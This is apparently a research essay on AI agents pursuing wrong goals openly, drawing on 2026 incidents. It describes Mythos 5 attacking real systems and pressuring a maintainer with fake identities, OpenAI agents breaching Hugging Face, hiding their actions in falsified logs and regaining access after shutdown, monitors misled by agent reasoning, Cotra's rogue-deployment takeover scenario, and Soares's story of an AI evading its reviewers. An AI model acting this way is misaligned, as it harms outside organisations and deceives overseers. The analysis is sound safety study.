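One warning sign appeared before release, but it was too weak to persuade anyone. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only the first version's training included a few environments designed to teach appropriate limits, such as an impossible task in which the only rewarded behaviour was accepting failure. Alignment tests rated the second version slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers removing those environments a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

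That decision involved no scheming. The tests measured something real, but they weren't precise or relevant enough to show how much it mattered.

### Testing again, with the right situation

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of the conditions that had caused them. One was a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Another set of tests gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. For the first test, the table gives the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person. For the second, it gives the share in which each model tried to leave the sandbox.

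| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Testers did not think of the right situation for testing Mythos 5 until after the model had attacked real systems. In that situation, it misbehaved in about four runs out of five, so a handful of runs would have been enough to reveal the problem. This result supports one part of the optimistic view, Carlsmith's expectation that an agent with nothing to hide will fail a suitable test.

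The percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise in normal use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a company because it has noticed that the company is fake may not attack a real one. But Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems.

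### Which monitors would have caught the models

People can also find a wrong goal by monitoring an agent's actions as it works, which should be easier if the agent isn't hiding anything. Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth.

The live monitors it built after the incidents, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The filters that prevent people from using Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, but largely because the exercises were about hacking from the start, so this isn't strong evidence that the filters detect a wrong goal.

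A separate filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checks whether an agent's actions are dangerous or go against the user's wishes. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, which would probably have prevented the harm in both cases. It would have blocked only 7% of the actions of the research model, whose work looked much like the normal exercises that the filter had instructions to allow.

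An offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcripts and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of its actions. The monitor raised an alarm about the research model mainly because that model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it.

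This weakens one of the usual reasons for confidence in open agents, which is that an overseer can do a better job by reading an agent's reasoning as well as seeing its actions. Access to the reasoning helped the overseer with the research model but made it worse at the job with Mythos 5. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone, because an agent that has persuaded itself of something false may also persuade the overseer when it honestly explains what it is doing.

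None of these monitors covered the exercises at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, especially those run by outside partners. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Is this goal misgeneralization?

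Shah and colleagues' definition depends on what the intended task was. Anthropic wanted the models to get the flag without attacking outsiders, and to stop if this was impossible. Mythos 5 fits the definition fairly well for that task. It could behave as intended, since a reminder at the right moment usually made it stop, and the definition counts a better prompt as a small adjustment. Without the reminder, it skilfully pursued something else, roughly "get the flag, whoever owns the systems in the way". If the intended task had been only to get the flag, the models would have pursued the right goal throughout, but in harmful ways.

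Opus 4.7 also fits, though less clearly, because it responded strongly to being told it lacked permission. The early Opus 4.6 is the weakest case, because it tried eight times to do the intended thing and faulty software stopped it.

This goal could plausibly have come from training that rewarded the right things. Many of these models' training environments are simulations, where a willingness to spare real systems doesn't affect the reward. Anthropic suggests that its models may have become biased towards concluding they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

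Anthropic had described this sort of failure before the incidents. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, uses the term "proxy misalignment" for bad behaviour that a model learns from unbalanced data, even though each example may look harmless. The update attributes Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour mainly to "accidental misgeneralization". Anthropic expected this source of misalignment to be less severe than others because the resulting behaviour would probably not be strategic or consistent across situations. The 2026 incidents are a partial exception, because Mythos 5 had no strategy beyond its exercise but followed one harmful plan within it for well over a thousand actions.

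**Training may have rewarded cheating.** If it did, the main fault was in the reward, and the failure is better called misspecification. Anthropic has found that training environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In an April review, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It later trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

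Two outside commentators also favour this explanation but draw very different conclusions from it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, which could lead to a takeover. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, also faults training on narrow measures of success, but finds no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control.

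Anthropic's training records fit this explanation less well. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common as training went on. In Mythos 5, it fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end. The model also became less likely to excuse a risky action by saying the environment was simulated. These cases were mild, though, and Anthropic isn't sure how closely they relate to what happened on the real internet. Flawed rewards could still have produced a general habit of finishing tasks regardless of the consequences.

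**The prompts may have been at fault.** None of them specified which systems were in scope, and "you have no internet access" describes the environment rather than instructing the model to stay off the internet. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the limits as explicit instructions. The scope reminders helped, but their effect on Mythos 5 more than halved within three turns, so stating the limits isn't enough. In tests of whether it would push past clear boundaries, the same model tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs.

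**The models may have sincerely believed something false.** Someone who fires a real gun believing it is a stage prop has made a terrible mistake but doesn't have a wrong goal. Anthropic's July account was close to this explanation. According to a critic whose list appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic also wrote to the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as a sign of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that statement.

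This explanation best fits the research model, which stopped in every rerun where Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. It fits Mythos 5 least well, because that model's actions barely changed when it acknowledged that the systems might be real. Even a sincere belief that the situation was fake would be a problem if the model formed it because it allowed the model to continue, since the model's goal would then be biasing how it judged the evidence.

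Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and found none, but it did find that training the model to respect limits in more varied environments reduces the problem. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these environments averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This improvement would be expected if the models had misgeneralized, because the extra environments separate "finish the task" from "finish the task within its limits", much as a few levels with a moved coin separated two possible goals in CoinRun. But the extra environments might also have helped by counteracting a habit that other environments had wrongly rewarded.

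Mythos 5's behaviour probably had a mixture of causes. It meets the definition of goal misgeneralization, and the incidents are reasonable evidence of how an agent behaves when it has a wrong goal and doesn't hide it. But unlike CoinRun, they aren't a clean example of a wrong goal arising from correct rewards. The cause matters less for whether tests find such a goal, because the testers faced the same problem either way.

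### How much a clean result shows

Mythos 5 wasn't the first model to surprise Anthropic after passing its tests. Anthropic saw the most concerning early behaviour from Mythos Preview when its own staff used the model in complex settings, rather than in its evaluations. The company had reviewed the model for 24 hours before that use, but later acknowledged that it hadn't known how much risk the model posed when it decided to allow it. While monitoring training, Anthropic had seen loosely similar forms of cheating, but it wasn't clear how they would carry over to real work.

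Some of the uncertainty is ordinary statistics. If a model fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, which for large n is about

p = 3 / n

A model that passes 150 runs could therefore still fail up to about 2% of the time, or 200 times in 10,000 similar situations. This estimate also assumes that the runs are independent. Anthropic's test for biased reasoning ran 12 scenarios five times each. If a model tends to do the same thing every time it is given the same scenario, those 60 runs amount to only 12 separate tests, and a model that passed them all could still fail up to about 22% of the time.

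More runs fix that problem, but they don't help with a kind of situation the tests leave out. A million runs of a solvable exercise in a closed simulation would have shown very little about what Mythos 5 does with an impossible exercise and an open connection.

Tests for the same fault can also rank the same models differently. On the test for biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, somewhat better than Opus 4.8. But in the impossible exercise, it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to do something severely harmful, so someone who used only the first test would have worried about the wrong model.

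Evaluators can make serious mistakes even when no one is deceiving them. Anthropic's staff made one when they first accepted the models' explanations in July, and the company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Reviewers of training environments made a similar mistake when they dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic has since written that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

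A test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on how the model interprets the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what an evaluator is looking for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one might expect the opposite. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in practice. A test can therefore rank models by safety fairly well while giving a poor estimate of how safe each one is.

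Outside reviewers can only catch problems that they are able to see. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

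METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

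That agreement is some evidence, since METR had reason to look for weak arguments and apparently found some. Reviewers who work from a developer's report can check whether its conclusions follow from its tests, but they would have difficulty discovering a situation that the developer never tested. METR's separate investigation of the four incidents may be more informative, because Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information.

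Testing is still useful. Anthropic found the incidents, published a transcript of the worst one, and added the missing scenarios to its standard tests before release. It now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution, which removes one of the conditions behind the incidents. Its newer models admit biased reasoning far more readily when asked, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2 on the biased-reasoning scale. Anthropic says it was not closely tracking this fault while it trained them, so they probably did not improve by being taught to pass that particular test.

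But the progress is uneven. In the impossible exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful more often than Opus 4.6, a much older model. They improved more clearly in the sandbox tests. Anthropic thinks its current training methods can probably fix the specific faults it found, but that other gaps in its tests are likely to remain.

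## How much harm is done before people stop the agent?

People will discover a wrong goal that tests miss only when an agent acts on it. The damage then depends on how fast the agent does harm and how long people take to stop it. People can be slow to catch an agent even when it isn't hiding anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent more than two days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

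### A simple sum

As a rough illustration,

harm before correction = harm per agent per hour × number of agents × correction delay in hours

The correction delay is the time from an agent's first harmful action until people have noticed it and stopped or retrained the agent.

Suppose a company uses 50 copies of an agent to handle complaints. The agent has learned to close cases instead of resolving them, and each copy wrongly closes two customers' accounts an hour. If staff switch the agents off after eight hours, they have 2 × 50 × 8 = 800 accounts to restore.

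A year later the company buys a better agent with the same fault. It works ten times as fast, and it is so useful that the company runs 500 copies. In eight hours these agents close 80,000 accounts. Staff would have to stop them in just under five minutes to keep the number to 800.

More capable agents tend to work faster and run in greater numbers. The delay before people stop them could get longer, because people tend to watch a more capable agent less closely, as they did with Mythos Preview. It could also get shorter, because AI monitors can read an agent's output much faster than people can.

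The sum also holds the number of agents fixed, so it underestimates the harm if agents recruit each other. Suppose ten more agents join every hour. After 10 hours they have done about 500 agent-hours of harmful work, and after 20 hours about 2,000, so doubling the delay quadruples the harm.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Ordinary software can also do harm very quickly. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the stockbroker Knight Capital, Knight installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers in the summer of 2012 but missed the eighth, where the update reactivated an old, defective function. On 1 August, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

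Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts and staff didn't act on them. When staff first tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to malfunction too. So people can notice a problem at once and still add to the harm while they work out its cause.

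Knight's software had no goal, so it did nothing to get around the people trying to stop it. An agent with a goal may try another route when people block the first, even if it isn't hostile to them and hides nothing. The harm in Knight's case was also only financial, and Knight bore most of it.

### What the sum leaves out

Like Christiano's low-stakes bound, the sum breaks down if an agent does something irreversible or disables correction.

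A short delay still helps beforehand, because it gives the agents fewer chances to take such an action. Suppose that each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of doing something irreversible. If 700 agents run for 60 hours, that makes 42,000 agent-hours, and the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^42,000 ≈ 4%

With ten times as many agents and ten times the delay, the chance is over 98%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and real agents wouldn't fail independently if they shared a flaw or passed discoveries to each other.

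### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The July attack is the best-documented case of many capable agents doing harm over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They did the work at OpenAI's offices for METR, with help from Redwood Research. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was far too much to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and made a number of mistakes.

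OpenAI was running ExploitGym, another capture-the-flag test, in which each agent must get its flag by using a particular known weakness in a program. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents without its usual safeguards against hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

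Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that agents can't exploit 30% to 40% of the programs through the intended weakness. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Agents that were stuck began looking for a way to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

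Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks.

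Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Hugging Face inferred this from the agents' actions, in an account that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues also had the agents' written reasoning, so their account is better evidence of motive. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a good score, not out of hostility.

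On 10 July an agent found working passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them on the message board. An agent first breached Hugging Face's own systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, by tricking one of the company's servers into handing over confidential data. News of this spread fast, and participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents already active on the board. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine for the first time, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers.

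By 13 July they had run commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected keys to Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

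The attack's initial drop from its peak was probably not the result of a deliberate attempt to end it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the agents unexpectedly. The rest carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

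The simple sum is also limited here because most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, and the harm came in jumps when one succeeded. A response on Sunday morning would have prevented fewer than half of the actions and come too late to stop the agents from gaining administrator access.

### How long people took to act

Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nobody put them together in time. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

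OpenAI took much longer. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated its agents and found Hugging Face credentials among their files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

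The table compares this with the other incidents of 2026. Times for the Hugging Face attack start at the first breach on 11 July.

| Incident | Time to notice | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, as handled by Hugging Face | At most 2.5 days | About 2.5 days |
| The same attack, as handled by OpenAI | About 8 days to the alert, 9 to recognise its part in the attack | About 8.5 days until it began shutting the test down |
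| Anthropic's four incidents | Up to about seven months | The runs were over before Anthropic noticed |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | At most about five weeks | At most about five weeks |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI's public admission. The seven-month figure in the table is for the Opus 4.6 incident. The figures for the UK institute are upper limits, based on a July test and a public report on 4 August.

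The table makes OpenAI look better than it should, because its staff saw signs of trouble long before the breach. In late May an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents taking an ExploitGym test. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software service and took it offline, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

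OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weakness and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents in the new runs were back on the internet about three hours after the first run started. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

Counting from the June alarm, OpenAI took 22 days to start shutting the agents down for good. Staff saw the behaviour but treated it as a technical fault or a tolerable side effect of testing. The agents did try to falsify records of their actions, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined was about fooling the automated scorer, not people, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that these attempts caused the delay. The case therefore counts against the expectation that people will quickly correct an agent that acts openly.

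The final response also took about five and a half hours, from the alert on 19 July to the first shutdowns. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI itself and took control of more machines. Three minutes before the shutdowns began, one agent captured the flag it had been assigned.

Stopping an agent may not remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the software service. They used these to regain administrator access. OpenAI later deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. It reported that it had shut down the research model's family by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July. A fair measure of the correction delay would include the time this cleanup took.

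OpenAI now wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour. Staff are then expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. That would cut the delay from eight and a half days to about an hour. The policy also reverses the default that failed in June, when staff let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI says the new monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knows what happened, so it could easily overestimate how well it would have done. These monitors also read the agents' reasoning, and one of Anthropic's monitors missed most of an attack because it treated what the agent had written as true.

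### What kept these events short of a catastrophe

None of the 2026 incidents came close to causing irreversible harm to a society. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its keys, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. An eight-day delay was survivable in this case, but whether it would be with more capable agents depends on what limited the harm.

**Narrow goals** probably did the most to limit the harm. The agents had access to far more at Hugging Face than they took, and almost everything they sought related to a test score. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agents made every destructive request to its cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. When Hugging Face cancelled their keys, some of the remaining agents decided to wait,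 and one posted a note telling the others that a key no longer worked, which is hardly how agents determined to stay in control would have reacted.

Greater capability doesn't automatically broaden a goal, so the protection from narrow goals could last. But it is weaker than it sounds, because wanting to pass a test was enough to make about 700 agents attack a company. The harm depends on the obstacles between an agent and its goal, and a more capable agent can consider more ways of getting past them. The agents' aims also weren't entirely narrow. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores so that others could learn from the results. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others, so this kind of work can continue after any single agent stops.

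**Limited access** helped less. OpenAI had given the agents a closed environment and a supply of software, and they used these to gain administrator access at another company. More capable agents will presumably be better at this. A computer with no connection to anything else would still contain them, but it is much less useful, and OpenAI had connected its test environment to shared services because some of its work needed them. The harm also depended on the target. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could have had more serious consequences. The agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it held information about their test. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they would have left a hospital alone if it had held that information.

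**Other people's defences** ended the attack. Hugging Face detected it with the help of AI, cut the agents off and, by its own account, used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Defences like these improve as AI does, so they could keep pace with the attackers, but they had no clear advantage here. Some leading commercial models refused to help with much of the analysis because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to switch to a Chinese open model.

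OpenAI has its own defences, but they weren't in use. It found that agents' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. In the simple sum, this is like removing 99 of every 100 misbehaving agents, so a company that ran a hundred times as many agents would have about as many misbehaving as before. Companies will also keep testing their most capable models without safeguards.

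Luck also limited the harm. If the coordinating agents hadn't stopped on 12 July, they might have gone much further before Hugging Face responded on the Monday. Agents also replaced a trusted test program in OpenAI's software service with one of their own, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other agent's environment ran it. This kind of luck doesn't depend on how capable the agents are, but people will need more of it as the number of agents grows.

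Being slow to identify the attacker adds a danger that the sum doesn't include. For about a week, Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't know that it was responsible. Schneier thinks the attack would have become an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. If agents broke into a military network by accident, a government might have to decide how to respond before anyone could tell it that the attack was unintended. The catastrophe would then come mainly from the human reaction, though an agent openly pursuing its goal would have set it off.

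### A by-product or a warning?

OpenAI says the attack was an unintended by-product of models trying to solve an evaluation. It blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and then received messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, is far more alarmed, writing in a personal capacity that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted individual agents.

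Cotra thinks that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Cotra expects the leading agents to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more work to those models, the group might gain control of the company's AI development. If governments and armies had come to depend on the same systems by then, the group could seize power. The six-month forecast covers only the ability to set up a rogue deployment.

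According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use inside AI companies plausibly already had the ability and motive to take that first step, by starting a minimal rogue deployment, before the July attack. Cotra, however, means a rogue deployment that lasts and grows.

The two readings essentially agree about what happened. "By-product" describes the agents' motive, and Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were trying to pass their test. That motive isn't reassuring, because people fear that an agent openly pursuing the wrong goal would cause harm as a by-product.

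The claim that the circumstances were rare is more doubtful. Developers deliberately train agents to persist and to work together, and give them longer and harder tasks every year. Impossible tasks are common in large collections of tests, and they also contributed to some of Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's own review found that agents probed systems outside their task more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. Some of this behaviour had earned them reward, so the fault lies partly in what OpenAI rewarded, not only in how the agents generalized. Something similar to the events in July will probably happen again, even if the exact combination does not. In the same report, OpenAI calls the incident a "critical shift in the security landscape".

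Cotra's "50%" is harder to defend. It is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure how close agents are to a takeover. The July agents did not try to keep themselves running after they were discovered, and their activity was conspicuous and had crashed a service. OpenAI stopped the tests within a day of understanding what was happening. To take over, agents would have to survive that response or avoid provoking it.

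Cotra's scenario relies on agents that hide from people for months, which would make them schemers. The scenario is more a reason to worry that open agents may become schemers than evidence that they could cause a catastrophe while remaining open. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have fooled human investigators if they had focused on that instead of on the scorer.

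## Does a capable agent with a wrong goal stay open about it?

Cotra thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have fooled human investigators if they had concentrated on that. If so, they stayed fairly open only because they were working on something else, and more capable agents might not stay open. A wrong goal is easier to manage only while the agent is open about it, and in 2026 capable agents deceived people while doing ordinary tasks. How worrying this is depends on whom an agent deceives and when it expects to benefit.

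### Whom an agent deceives, and when it benefits

An agent that has to book a table at a full restaurant might falsely tell the staff that its user is a food critic. This would deceive an outsider, but the user could read the whole conversation and see the lie.

An agent might instead hide a step from the people who oversee it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes two cases from early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model gave itself permission to edit something that was off limits, then removed the evidence and described this as innocent tidying. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words labeled the tidying a "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it had no permission to read, then gave an estimate with a margin of error narrow enough to be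 right but wide enough not to look suspicious. Anthropic says such cover-ups were extremely rare, and the final version seems to behave better. The Hugging Face agents also hid steps by falsifying their logs, though they were trying to fool an automated scorer.

A schemer hides its goal itself, and expects to benefit only once nobody can correct it.

| Kind of deception | Whom the agent misleads | When it expects to benefit |
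|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an outsider | A stranger, a customer or another organisation | During the task |
| Hiding a step | The people or software checking its work | During the task |
| Scheming | The people who could retrain it | After they have lost the power to correct it |

The same act can belong in different rows, depending on why the agent did it. An agent might falsify a log to pass a test or to survive until it can take over, and the log would look the same. Investigators therefore need evidence of what the agent was trying to achieve.

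An agent that hides steps is only partly open. It has no long-term plan to escape correction, but it removes evidence that would help people discover its goal.

### Why an open agent might start hiding

An agent that cares about nothing after its current project may still conceal things during the project if it is a long one. Carlsmith acknowledges that this can closely resemble a schemer's long-term planning.

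The motive might also outlast the project. If developers sometimes go back and change old scores, a model could come to care that a score in a database never changes, which would give it a reason to keep control of that database indefinitely. Carlsmith therefore advises caution about editing scores after the fact.

Correction can also teach an agent to hide. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks out of 1,000, and reviewers catch 60 of those cases and penalise them in further training. The reviewers will catch nothing next time if the model has learned not to cheat, but also if it has only learned not to cheat where they tend to look and still cheats on at least 40 tasks. They can tell the difference only by checking in a way that the penalties didn't cover.

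Carlsmith adds that a test may not tempt a model to misbehave if a penalty follows. Some models might care whether training strengthens their behaviour. If such a model knows that developers will train against whatever the test reveals, it has no reason to misbehave there, so its good result is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

### An AI that deceives without meaning to

Nate Soares, who introduced the phrase "sharp left turn", thinks that training an agent not to deceive could fail even if it removed every deceptive impulse. He argues that the agent can still reach a deceptive plan by combining habits of thought that are harmless and useful on their own, an argument known as deep deceptiveness.

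Soares illustrates this with an invented AI that is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deceptive outputs, so it has learned an internal filter that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. The story then goes as follows:

1. The AI prepares its longest ever set of instructions. It applies a habit that has recently served it well, which is to simplify a plan and look for flaws. It notices that longer instructions have led to disproportionately longer delays, and estimates a more than 1% chance that these ones will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
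2. The delays really happen because people are reading the instructions and deciding whether to reject them. The AI doesn't realise this. Its training left out the cases in which people stopped it, and thinking about human review is close enough to deception for the filter to block it.
3. The AI looks for patterns in the delays. It finds that unfamiliar instructions take longer, and that the delays seem to have something to do with the operators. At this point the filter shuts the line of thought down.
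4. Another part of the AI notices that its thinking has stalled and treats this as an ordinary fault. It tries a different habit, which is to translate a hard problem into a network of points and weighted links. The operators become points in the network, and their tendency to check things carefully becomes a set of numbers.
5. The AI searches the network and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the long one.

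The AI has found a way to get past its reviewers without thinking about deceiving anyone. The filter didn't trigger because it had never been applied to networks of this kind. Extending the filter to these networks might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic, which use the same method. The AI then translates its solution back into ordinary terms, sees that it already had all the knowledge it needed, and starts to investigate why it couldn't think certain thoughts directly.

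Soares argues that deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI with its immediate goal, and a good general problem-solver tends to find and use such facts. Developers could change the world so that deception never helps, or they could make sure that the AI never combines its abilities in a way that exploits its usefulness. Soares thinks the second option is possible but requires a far deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than developers expect to need.

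Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to think in stranger ways. Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, wondered why an AI would use an abstract network to get around its filter rather than something more mundane. Xu also thought that most people working on honest AI want to train it to report its own thinking faithfully, not just penalise deception. Soares replied that some researchers at major companies do seem to plan to rely on penalties alone, and that shallow training in honest reporting could break down in a similar way.

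The argument gives good reason to think an AI could deceive people even if it has no deceptive intent. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. The AI in the story also gains nothing beyond its current task, so its behavior is closer to hiding a step than to scheming.

### The maintainer who refused the code

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

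In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

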